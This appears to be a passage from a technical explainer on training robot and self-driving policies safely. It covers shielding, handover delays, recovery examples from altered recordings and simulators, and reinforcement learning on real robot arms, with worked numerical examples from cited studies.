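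Shielding uses a model of the machine to decide whether an action is safe. In model predictive shielding, engineers first design a simple fallback, such as braking to a standstill. Whenever the learner proposes an action, the program simulates that action followed by the fallback. It accepts the action only if the simulated machine comes safely to rest. Otherwise, it runs the fallback.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a parked lorry 12.5 metres away. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. Every 0.1 seconds, the learner proposes to drive on at the same speed, and the program checks the proposal. The program accepts the first step, which leaves 11.5 metres, and the second, which leaves 10.5. A third would leave only 9.5 metres, so the program brakes, and the car stops half a metre from the lorry.

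The safety proof follows the same pattern. If the car starts in a state from which the fallback works, every accepted action leads to another such state, and the fallback also keeps the car in such states, so the learner can propose any action without causing a collision.

This depends on the model being accurate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the program still starts braking at the same point, and the car hits the lorry at 4 m/s.

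Braking is safe but may stop the learner from making progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that runs before the fallback. When the program rejects an action, the planner looks five steps ahead for a sequence that makes progress and always keeps the fallback available. If it finds none, the program uses the fallback. The learner trains on the planner's actions and receives a penalty for the action the program rejected.

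The tests covered 13 simulated tasks. In the eight with moving obstacles, the new method overrode the learner about 21 times per run on average, compared with about 90 for ordinary shielding. Three reinforcement learning methods that discouraged unsafe behaviour without blocking it had up to about 12 safety violations per run on these tasks. But on one task, the new method overrode the learner 105 times per run, so the finished policy relied heavily on the shield.

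The guarantee requires a perfect model in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. When the shield intervened, planning took about 0.4 seconds per time step, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 4 metres. Banerjee and colleagues say that faster code would help. On a real vehicle, the program would also need to start the fallback if the planner did not finish in time.

### Handover delay and the expert's ability to recover

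At 10 m/s, a car travels 10 metres during a one-second delay, before any correction begins. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 10 metres to stop, so the gate has to act when the obstacle is at least 20 metres away. At 20 m/s, the car travels 20 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, for a total of 60. With the same delay and braking, a machine moving at 1.5 m/s, like the forest drone, would need only about 1.7 metres.

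The delay includes the time the gate takes to detect the problem and the time the expert takes to understand it. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a human can't quickly recognise and react to danger. LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause while control changes hands, which is reasonable when it is handling fabric that stays where it is, but not when the robot is a moving car.

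A gate could compensate for the time a handover takes by predicting deviations early. Zhang and Cho trained SafeDAgger once with a classifier that predicted the learner's deviation one second ahead and found a similar trend. If such a prediction is correct and the handover takes one second, the expert gains control just as the deviation begins. If the handover takes two seconds at 10 m/s, the expert gains control 10 metres after the deviation begins.

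Even an expert who takes over immediately may be unable to recover. Suppose the machine follows x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), and its motor limits u to between -1 and 1. From x = 1.9, the expert can push with full force to reduce the deviation to 1.85, then keep reducing it. From x = 2.1, the same push leaves a deviation of 2.15, which keeps growing. The gate therefore has to hand control to the expert before x reaches 2.

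If the handover takes one step and the learner pushes the wrong way with full force during that step, the gate has to act before x reaches 0.67. If the handover takes two steps, no state is safe, because even from a start on course the learner can push the machine to 1 and then to 2.5, from which the expert can't bring it back. A gate that checks only the present state would detect no error at that start. The gate's safety depends on the worst the learner could do before the expert takes control.

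### Gates compared with expert-only execution

With expert-only execution, the learner's errors endanger the machine only if the expert follows them, as PLATO's planner does when λ is too large. A provably correct gate offers comparable protection while letting the learner act. It needs accurate dynamics, obstacle positions and a reliable fallback, much of which PLATO's planner also needs, so a laboratory that can build such a gate may be able to use a planner as the expert instead. The gate's fallback is easier to provide than a planner, however, because it only has to stop the machine safely, not perform the task.

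A learned gate offers weaker protection because it can fail in the same unfamiliar states as the policy. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action at 1% of steps, and its gate catches 95% of such actions in tests on familiar roads. At ten steps per second, the policy proposes 6 dangerous actions per minute and the gate lets 0.3 through. If most of them come from unfamiliar states where the gate catches only half, up to 3 per minute get through.

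An ensemble reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a glass door doesn't show up in the camera image, all five networks receive the same misleading picture and may output the same command to fly straight ahead. The discrepancy test would catch the mistake if the expert knew where the door was, but SafeDAgger's classifier would have to detect the mistake from the same picture.

*Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, still divides these methods by whether the robot asks for help or a human takes over, and says that each kind trades off coverage, safety and expert effort.

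## Recovery examples from altered recordings and simulation

Even a well-designed gate sometimes gives an unfinished policy control of the machine. To get recovery examples without this, developers can either alter an expert's recordings so that the machine appears to be off course, or let the learner act in a simulator and keep it off the real machine until training is over.

These approaches satisfy expert-only execution in different senses. With altered recordings, the learner never acts, so all the data are off-policy. A simulator lets the learner act without running it on the physical machine, so the laboratory gets on-policy data without risking hardware, but every error in the simulator becomes an error in the training data.

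### Side cameras and shifted images

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at the chip maker NVIDIA to steer a car from a single camera image. The team collected about 72 hours of driving, all of it by people and most of it on roads in New Jersey, and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane.

Bojarski and colleagues warn that a car trained only on recordings of human driving will slowly drift off the road, so they mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera's picture looks like what the centre camera would record if the car were too far to the left, so the team paired it with a command to steer back to the right. After training, the network needed only the centre camera.

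Software produced all other shifts and all changes of direction by warping the image from the nearest camera. It drew the size of each shift from a bell curve twice as wide as the spread the team measured in human drivers. It replaced the human's steering command with one that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, describes an early check in which a network learned to tell which of the three cameras had taken a picture. A single picture therefore contains information about the car's sideways position.

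Bojarski and colleagues give no formula for the corrected command, but a simple one illustrates the geometry. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s on a straight road, and the picture shows it 0.5 metres too far to the right. In two seconds it covers d = 40 metres. Over that distance the offset y has to fall to zero, and the car has to end up pointing straight ahead. A smooth curve that does this is

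y(s) = 0.5 × (1 − 3(s/d)² + 2(s/d)³),

where s is the distance travelled so far. NVIDIA's network outputs steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. At the start of the curve,

1/r = 6 × 0.5 / 40² ≈ 0.0019,

so the label is a left turn with a radius of about 530 metres. The human driver's command at that moment was to go straight. If the picture also shows the car pointing 0.02 radians (about one degree) too far to the right, the label needs another 4 × 0.02 / 40 = 0.002, and the radius falls to about 260 metres. At this speed, one degree of wrong direction takes about as much steering to correct as half a metre of wrong position.

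The picture in this example is only approximate, although the label is exact. The software had no 3D model of the scene, so it treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. If the camera shifts sideways by half a metre, the whole of a pole 10 metres ahead should move by about 2.9 degrees in the picture. The software moves the foot of the pole by that much. But it treats a point on the pole at half the camera's height as ground 20 metres away and moves it by only 1.4 degrees, and it doesn't move the part above the horizon at all, so the pole ends up leaning. Bojarski and colleagues found that such distortions caused no great trouble in training, although they get worse as the shift grows.

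The network steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive from NVIDIA's office to a nearby town, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each intervention lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulation tests, a person took over about once every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without an intervention. The team published no comparison with a network trained without shifted images, so nobody can tell from these drives how much the shifts contributed.

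### Altered paths in ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, does include such a comparison. A separate perception system turned the sensor data into a top-down drawing of the road and traffic lights, with other road users shown as boxes. The network used this drawing to predict the car's path over the next two seconds, and a conventional controller steered along it. A program can show the car off course by redrawing the scene, which avoids the distortion of warped pictures.

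The team had about 30 million examples, equal to roughly 60 days of continuous driving. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on all of them still got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have driven around it.

To make a recovery example, the program took a recorded stretch of driving, moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. Then it fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the altered midpoint, to the original end, so that the second half of the path showed how to get back. The program threw out paths that curved too sharply. Altered examples got a tenth of the weight of real ones, to keep the policy from learning to swerve.

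Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the team kept those on purpose. Bansal and colleagues wanted to penalise collisions directly, but the human drivers had never had one. Once the network could roughly follow the recorded paths, a collision penalty would have had almost nothing left to act on. The altered paths kept supplying collisions throughout training. The penalty is

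(1/WH) × sum over all points of (B × Obj),

where W and H are the width and height of the drawing in points, B is the predicted probability that the car covers a point, and Obj is 1 if another road user covers that point and 0 otherwise. A similar penalty applied to leaving the road.

When an altered path hits a parked car, the imitation part of the training still rewards the network for following it. The team tried halving the weight of imitation. They also tried switching it off for a random half of the examples, which they called imitation dropout.

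They compared five policies in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Approaching a parked car | Starting off course before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Collided about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| With altered paths | Collided about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds |
| With altered paths and penalties | Collided about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds |
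| The same, with half weight on imitation | Collided about half the time | Always recovered |
| The same, with imitation dropout instead | Collided in 10% of runs | Always recovered |

All five models handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following, so easy tests would not have shown the differences between them. Training on the altered paths clearly taught the car to recover, but it did little to help it pass the parked car until the team combined it with penalties and imitation dropout. Some of the failures in the remaining 10% may have been unavoidable, since in the hardest variations the car approached too fast to get around the parked one.

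In another test, the car came up behind a slower one. Some policies braked to a stop and stayed there. The policy trained with imitation dropout tried to pass in the two most extreme cases and grazed the left edge of the road. The policy trained with half weight on imitation did better here, so no single training method was best in every test.

The cloned policy never recovered once off course, yet it predicted the human's path more accurately than the final policy on 10,000 recorded examples. Simchowitz and colleagues saw a similar mismatch on their constructed machines, but this comparison used real driving data.

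Waymo then ran the final policy on a real car. Bansal and colleagues report that it reproduced the behaviour seen in simulation, including turns and stops at stop signs, but they give no failure rate. They say the policy was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning. It couldn't handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs, and it was sometimes too aggressive in unusual situations. They expected a policy to need a good deal of practice in simulation for merging and other manoeuvres that depend on how people respond.

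### A fast drone trained among simulated trees

A simulator lets the learner practise as much as necessary. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) trained a drone policy entirely in simulation and then flew it on a real quadrotor without further training.

Their expert was a planner with a complete 3D map of the simulated scene and the drone's exact position and speed. At each moment it sampled 50,000 possible paths for the next second. It scored them by how closely they followed a safe route to the goal and how near they came to obstacles. The planner treated the drone as a ball of radius r = 0.2 metres. With the nearest obstacle at a distance d from the ball's centre, the collision cost at each point of a path was

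4 − d²/r² if d is at most 0.4 metres, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty is therefore zero at 40 centimetres and 3 when the ball just touches the obstacle, and the planner multiplied it by 1,000. Sampling so many paths takes far too long for a drone in flight, but a simulator can be paused while the planner runs.

The planner supplied its three best paths instead of one, to avoid the averaging problem described for DART. The policy also output three paths, each with an estimated collision cost. For each of the planner's paths, training moved the policy's closest path towards it and the other two only slightly. A conventional controller then followed a path with a low estimated cost.

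The team used DAgger in 850 randomly generated scenes, each with a safe route, and limited how far the network could stray from that route. The drone followed the network's path only while it was within the limit, and otherwise a controller flew it along the route. The limit started at zero, so at first the network never flew the drone. After every 30 scenes, the program retrained the network and raised the limit by 25 centimetres, until it reached the maximum of 6 metres after 720 scenes. The limit was useful even in simulation, where crashes do no damage, because a crash ends the flight and frequent early crashes would have left little useful data.

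Colour images from a simulator look rather different from real ones, so the team trained the policy on depth images, in which each point records a distance. They calculated these from two simulated cameras with a method similar to the one in their real depth sensor, which gave the simulated images the same kinds of holes and noise as the real ones. A policy trained on colour images did much worse, even in simulation.

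The real drone made 31 flights in forests and on snowy mountain slopes:

| Average speed | Success | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | All flights | None |
| 5 m/s | All flights | None |
| 7 m/s | 8 of 10 flights | Obstacles came into view late because the drone was turning quickly |
| 10 m/s | 60% of flights | Openings less than a metre wide |

The drone also completed 19 flights around buildings, ruins and a derailed train at 3 to 7 m/s without crashing. The team didn't fly it faster there because they feared destroying it. It also passed through a gap about 80 centimetres wide in all six additional flights at 3 and 5 m/s.

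Tests in simulation suggest that a better simulator alone would not have prevented the drop at 10 m/s. In a simulated forest, where the physics matched its training exactly, the policy also succeeded in only 60% of flights at that speed. Even the planner, with its perfect map, often found no safe path at 10 m/s. The two forests differed and the flights were few, so the equal percentages don't show that the simulator was accurate.

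### A simulator learned from recordings

Loquercio and colleagues could build useful scenes from simple trees, blocks and cylinders. A driving policy has to respond to far more on a public road, and building it all by hand would be a huge task. The company comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, instead makes simulators from recorded drives. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds.

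The older kind estimates the distance to every point in a recorded picture and calculates how the scene would look from a slightly different position. This improves on NVIDIA's method, which assumed flat ground, and it lets the learner choose where the car goes. Distortions in the calculated pictures limit the car to small departures from the recorded path, typically less than 4 metres.

The newer kind of simulator is a world model, a network trained to predict the next picture from the previous ones and the car's movement. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the resulting picture, and the policy chooses again.

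No human drove through these generated scenes, so the simulator has to provide the labels too. Goff and colleagues gave the world model a second output that predicts the path to take, and trained it on the paths of human drivers. By itself, this output would have the same weakness as behaviour cloning, so during the simulated drive they also give the world model frames from later in the recording. Because these frames show where the human's car ended up, the world model can predict a path there from the off-course position. When they push the simulated car half a metre to the left, it returns to the recorded position.

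Like the 3D map in the drone experiment, the later frames are available only to the expert. The finished policy has to find its way back using only past frames.

comma.ai first released a policy that learned from the world model's paths but still drove through pictures from the older simulator. The company's release post *openpilot 0.11* (2026) describes a policy trained on both paths and pictures from the world model. The company believes this is the first robotics product shipped to users that it trained fully in a learned simulator, a claim nobody else seems to have checked.

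The world model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It generates 12.2 frames per second on one graphics processor. A simulated second needs five frames, so training runs at more than twice real time on each processor. The simulated drives use the most recently saved copy of the policy, which may be slightly behind the one in training, so comma.ai calls the method "near on-policy". The program adds random errors to steering, acceleration, braking and response times.

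The older simulator could reproduce only small changes in speed. The policy therefore got few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a suitable speed, and it did not reliably drive at a reasonable speed on highways. *openpilot 0.11* reports that the new policy is better at this. The published evidence is a set of simulated tests and a rise in how often users choose the mode in which the policy controls speed. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about collisions.

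### Learning from rewards in simulated traffic

Other developers now use reinforcement learning instead of an expert at this stage, and the simulator scores the policy's driving. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) introduces AlpaGym, software for this kind of training in scenes reconstructed from real drives, where every steering and braking decision changes what happens next.

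*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to a driving network that already works. The policy proposes a path, and a separate model of the car's motion calculates where the car would actually go. Because the motion model is separate, engineers can check it against a real car without judging any generated pictures.

A much smaller project, *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), trained its policy on 100,000 generated episodes of three seconds each, or about 83 hours. It then refined the policy in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, and ran it on a small ground vehicle. Short episodes give the generated world less time to become inaccurate, but they can also end before the policy's mistakes have their full effect, which is a good reason to add a stage in a conventional simulator.

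There is little evidence from real roads. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that its training process has run from start to finish and that test drivers noticed better driving, but it gives no road-test figures. For robots, the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes LUMOS, a method for training skills inside a learned world model and transferring them to a real robot without further tuning.

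The table compares the main projects. In the first two, the learner never acts anywhere, and in the others it acts only in simulation.

| Project | Where the learner acts | What corrects it | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojarski and colleagues | Nowhere | A calculated steering command | Warped pictures |
| Bansal and colleagues | Nowhere | The altered path and penalties | Recorded traffic that can't react |
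| Loquercio and colleagues | Hand-built simulator | A planner with a full map | Flight physics |
| *openpilot 0.11* | Learned simulator | A world model with later frames | Generated pictures |
| NVIDIA | Reconstructed scenes | A score for the driving | Simulated traffic and the scoring rule |

### Tyres, grippers and rotors

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that policies trained inside a learned model are sensitive to that model's accuracy and bias. The effect of a model error is easiest to calculate when the error is in the forces.

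Suppose a car can take a bend with a radius of 50 metres at up to √(μ × 9.81 × 50) m/s without sliding, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. If the simulator sets μ to 0.9, the limit is 21 m/s, and a policy that takes the bend at 19 m/s never slides in training. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the limit is 15.7 m/s, so at 19 m/s the car leaves the road.

More on-policy data from the same simulator would not help, because an expert that plans with μ = 0.9 would label the learner's dangerous speed of 19 m/s as correct.

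Contact forces cause the same problem for a robot hand. Two fingers holding a 300-gram cup must each press with about 1.8 newtons if the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.8, but with 3.7 newtons if μ is 0.4. If the simulator sets μ to 0.8 and the real value is 0.4, a policy that has learned to press with 2.5 newtons will hold the simulated cup but drop the real one.

For the fast drone, Loquercio and colleagues name air flow, motor delays and falling battery voltage as differences between the simulated machine and the real one. If the simulator leaves out a motor delay of 0.05 seconds, the real drone, flying at 10 m/s, starts to turn half a metre late. That could easily keep it from getting through an opening less than a metre wide.

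Engineers can measure the real machine more carefully, or vary the simulated one during training. If the simulated grip ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, a policy has to take the bend slowly or work out from the car's behaviour how slippery the road is. comma.ai adds random errors in steering and response times for the same reason. But variation only protects against differences within the chosen range, and a wide range can make the policy needlessly slow on a dry road.

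### Drivers who don't react, or react too well

In a plain replay of a recording, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the learner does. Suppose the learner pulls in 10 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 3 m/s faster. The recorded car keeps its speed and hits the learner's car after 3.3 seconds. A real driver would probably brake. Braking immediately at 1 m/s² would avoid the collision, because the gap would shrink by only 4.5 metres before the speeds matched. A policy trained on replays may therefore learn never to merge in dense traffic.

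Simulated drivers who react can cause the opposite error, which is worse because it makes the policy too bold instead of too cautious. If they always brake at once, the policy learns that it may pull in with a 10-metre gap. A real driver who looks up two seconds later closes the gap by 6 metres before braking and another 4.5 metres while braking, so the cars touch.

Goff and colleagues list among the limits of their older simulator that other drivers don't react to the policy's car. NVIDIA supplies a traffic model, trained from data, whose simulated drivers do react. The model's value depends on how well it predicts people's responses to driving that people rarely do, such as a sudden swerve by a partially trained policy.

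Ignoring other drivers' reactions can still work well. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, assumed that the car's actions have no effect on anyone else. This let them calculate how well every possible action would have turned out at each moment of a recorded drive. They trained a camera policy on the results without running it during training. The policy ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard at the time, even though the traffic in those tests did react to the car. That is good evidence that much of driving depends little on other people's reactions. But CARLA's drivers are simulated, so the result doesn't show how the policy would merge among people.

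### Pictures that give away the answer

Images calculated from a recording contain errors where the recording lacks information. The older comma.ai simulator has to fill in whatever a parked van was hiding, and it gets reflections and headlights wrong at night because they don't move with the surfaces they appear on.

A policy can also learn to steer by these faults and ignore the road, which Goff and colleagues call cheating. In that simulator, the distortion grows with the distance from the recorded position, and the correct action is to return to that position, so the distortion indicates how to steer. Real camera pictures contain no such distortion, so on a real road this policy would behave as if the car were always on course. The leaning poles in NVIDIA's 2016 pictures could have given its network the same clue, but that network steered too well on real roads to have relied on them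 entirely.

According to *openpilot 0.11*, a policy won't cheat if it is much simpler than the simulator. A small network probably can't detect every subtle flaw in a large network's output, but it might still detect crude ones, and the post includes no test that rules this out.

World models have a different weakness, which closely resembles the learner's own. They train on real pictures, but in a long simulated drive each new picture depends on earlier generated ones, so small errors can build up. *HelloWorld* (2026), which connects a world model to an existing driving policy, calls this a central challenge because both networks move further from anything in the recording. To prepare the world model for this, *HelloWorld* trains it partly on its own output, much as DAgger does for a policy. comma.ai added noise to its world model's training for a similar reason.

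The generated movement can also differ from the commanded one. Suppose the policy moves the car 1 metre to the side, but the generated picture shows a shift of only 0.8 metres. The label still corrects a full metre, so on a real road the policy would steer 25% too hard whenever the car was off course. comma.ai compares the commanded shift with the one visible in the generated pictures, and reports that changing how it generates the pictures brought the two much closer.

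Simulated rare events are harder to check because there may be no recording to compare them with. Waymo (2026) points out in *The Waymo World Model* that most driving simulators learn only from their developer's own road data, which covers a limited range of experience. Waymo's model also uses broader knowledge of the world to generate camera and lidar data for events the company's cars have almost never met. A policy trained on this data learns to handle a tornado or a flooded street as the model generates it, which may be inaccurate even if the images look convincing.

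## Robot arms trained on demonstrations and then on their own attempts

Cloth, cardboard and liquids are hard to simulate accurately, so developers who want a robot arm to fold laundry or make coffee often train the policy on its own attempts on the real machine. They usually train it on human demonstrations first. Only the human expert controls the arm during this first stage, which ends once the policy is good enough that its failures do little harm.

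In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In the practice experiments, it controlled two arms with simple grippers, mounted at a table, and set their joint positions 50 times a second.

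### From demonstrations to practice

In the first stage, people teleoperate the robots, steering the arms by remote control while software records the images and movements. Physical Intelligence pre-trained the network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. It then used behaviour cloning to train the network further on demonstrations of a single task, such as making espresso.

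A policy that copies people also copies their pace, and working through a remote control is slow. Corrections don't solve this problem. Amin and colleagues say that taking over from a moving robot disrupts the task, and that even skilled operators can't reliably improve details such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and leave the rest to practice:

1. The robot attempts the task with the current policy. In some attempts it acts alone, and in others an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong, as in HG-DAgger.
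2. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The program trains a second network, the value network, to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. Failed attempts count as extremely long ones.
4. The program labels each recorded action "positive" or "negative", depending on how much progress followed it.
5. The program retrains the policy on all the data for the task, with the label as an extra input. When the robot next runs, the input is always "positive".

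The label depends on the advantage, which compares the progress the robot made with the progress the value network expected. In the practice stage, the program measures it over 50 steps, or one second:

advantage = predicted steps remaining before − predicted steps remaining after − 50.

Suppose the value network predicts 1,000 more steps just before the robot grasps a sleeve. If it predicts 900 more steps one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is 1,000 − 900 − 50 = 50, so the grasp saved about a second. If the robot instead drops the sleeve and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250.

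An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which Amin and colleagues usually set so that about 40% of the practice data passed. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they let only about 10% pass. The cloned policy was already reliable at this task but slow, and a strict threshold picks out its fastest moments. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes the operator corrects well.

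Bad actions stay in the training data, so the network learns which actions go with the label "negative". A more common method, advantage-weighted regression, gives poor actions little or no weight. When Amin and colleagues trained a policy that way on the same laundry data, it succeeded reasonably often but worked more slowly.

The labels also make it possible to exaggerate the difference between good and average actions when the robot runs. Amin and colleagues exaggerated it only moderately, because strong settings can make the robot move too aggressively.

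### Gains in speed and reliability

Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with policies trained only on demonstrations. On the espresso task and a laundry task with varied clothing, practice more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the varied laundry.

Most of the gain in throughput probably came from the robot working faster. If the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, the failure rate halves, but throughput rises by only 12.5% if the robot keeps the same pace. To double throughput, the robot would also have to make about 78% more attempts per hour.

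The experiment with T-shirts and shorts gives the clearest evidence that practice itself helps, because people judged the robots' attempts but gave no corrections or new demonstrations. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds.

In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the cloned policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this took no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is less clear how much the robot learned from its own attempts.

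All these figures are Physical Intelligence's own. The company also reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs suggest the policies are useful outside a short test, but they don't give a failure rate.

Amin and colleagues did not test whether an equal amount of extra demonstrations would have helped as much. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence from 12 benchmark object-handling tasks. Its method learns from demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, without human corrections. Policies cloned from five to ten times as many demonstrations still performed worse. However, the method also plans ahead while the robot is running, so practice may not account for the whole difference.

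### Learning on the arm within hours

π\*0.6 needs a very large pre-trained network. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a much smaller network for each task, and most of the learning took place on the real arm. They call their system HIL-SERL.

An operator manually controls the arm for about five minutes to collect pictures of success and failure. The program uses them to train a classifier that recognises a completed task and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The policy then controls the arm, and the operator can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that a person can push and twist in every direction.

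The program learns a Q-function, which estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given state. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from everything recorded during practice. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimated reward.

Rewards lose value with time, so faster completion scores higher. For inserting a memory card, each step multiplies the reward by 0.97, and the policy takes ten steps a second. A success at the imitation policy's average time of 8.3 seconds is therefore worth 0.08, while a success at the HIL-SERL policy's average time of 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23.

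| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

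Each figure comes from 100 trials, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The training time of 1 to 2.5 hours given in the abstract does not cover the timing belt task.

For Jenga and the pan, the imitation policy came from ordinary behavior cloning. For the other tasks, it came from HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. The HG-DAgger policies also controlled the arm during training, so most of this comparison is between two ways of using practice rather than between practice and no practice. HG-DAgger copies the operator's corrections, while HIL-SERL also learns from the results of the robot's own actions.

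A further experiment on three of the tasks included policies cloned from 200 demonstrations, which is a direct comparison with expert-only execution:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, no demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
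| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without demonstrations, the robot never learned any of the tasks, probably because random movements almost never complete a task and earn the reward. Demonstrations made the pan task learnable, but the dashboard panel also required corrections. Recording more demonstrations didn't improve cloning in the pan task, where 200 demonstrations worked about as well as 20 (46% and 47%).

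At first the operator intervened often and for long stretches, and later only briefly. By the end of training, the share of steps under human control had fallen to zero. Luo and colleagues warn that the operator shouldn't complete the task for the robot too often. Otherwise the Q-function overestimates the early policy's chance of success, because the robot succeeded from states that the policy couldn't have handled alone.

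These are again the developers' own results. Another team used the public HIL-SERL software as a baseline for *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method for learning with human corrections. The team ran HIL-SERL on a different arm and five tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. This helps check whether HIL-SERL works on other equipment, but the team had adapted the software to its own robot and was promoting a competing method.

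Other researchers have applied similar training to vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) cites ConRFT, which combines cloning with a Q-function, and HAPO, which uses human interventions to steer the model away from unwanted movements. The paper criticises this line of work for applying reinforcement learning to the entire task instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly preparing the policy for changes in what the camera sees.

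### Updating between attempts or during them

HIL-SERL retrains the policy while the arm is working and regularly sends the arm the new version. Physical Intelligence instead collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy and then starts another batch. *Physical AI* points out that working in batches lets engineers test each new policy independently before the next round.

An update can make a policy worse. In π\*0.6's box-assembly task, throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. A bad update there wastes time and cardboard, but on a machine that could hurt someone, engineers would want to detect the decline before giving the new policy control.

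### Learning from fixed data

Reinforcement learning can train a new policy without running it, using a fixed set of recordings and their rewards. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes this method, called offline reinforcement learning, as a lower-risk alternative. The method satisfies expert-only execution if all the recordings show an expert acting, but not if they include attempts by earlier policies, because those policies have already controlled a machine.

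Suppose a robot presses a memory card into a slot. In the recordings, a force of 5 newtons succeeds 60% of the time and 10 newtons succeeds 80%. Unlike cloning, offline learning can rank these two actions and choose 10 newtons, even if the operators usually used 5.

The recorded data include no pushes at 15 newtons. A network that extends the trend predicts 100% success at that force, so the policy would choose it. But Luo and colleagues explain that slightly too much force can tilt the card in the gripper. In HIL-SERL, the arm would try the stronger push and fail, which would lower the estimate, but training on fixed data provides no such correction. Searching for the best action makes the problem worse because it favours the actions whose value the network most overestimates.

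One remedy is to lower the estimates for actions that don't appear in the recordings. Another is to copy only recorded actions and give more weight to the better ones. Both keep the policy close to what the robot has already done, so they may miss a faster movement that nobody has tried.

π\*0.6 avoids guessing in a similar way. Its value network predicts the outcome of the recorded behaviour and doesn't estimate the value of untried actions. Each round of retraining is therefore offline, and new actions come from the next round on the robot, through the policy's randomness and the operator's corrections. Amin and colleagues describe this exploration as fairly basic, and say that it works when the cloned policy already behaves sensibly.

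The results above also compare offline learning alone with offline learning followed by practice on real robots. Physical Intelligence had pre-trained the demonstration-only policy with offline reinforcement learning, which gave a better starting point than ordinary cloning. Practice then more than doubled throughput on the two hardest tasks. But the practised policies also had more data, so the comparison doesn't show how well offline learning would do with an equally large set of recordings in which people tried many speeds and deliberately included failures.

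### Force limits and cheap failures

HIL-SERL can let a poor policy move an arm partly because an impedance controller limits how hard the arm pushes. The policy sets a target position ten times a second. The impedance controller, which makes the arm behave like a spring with a shock absorber, pulls the gripper towards that target and updates its commands 1,000 times a second.

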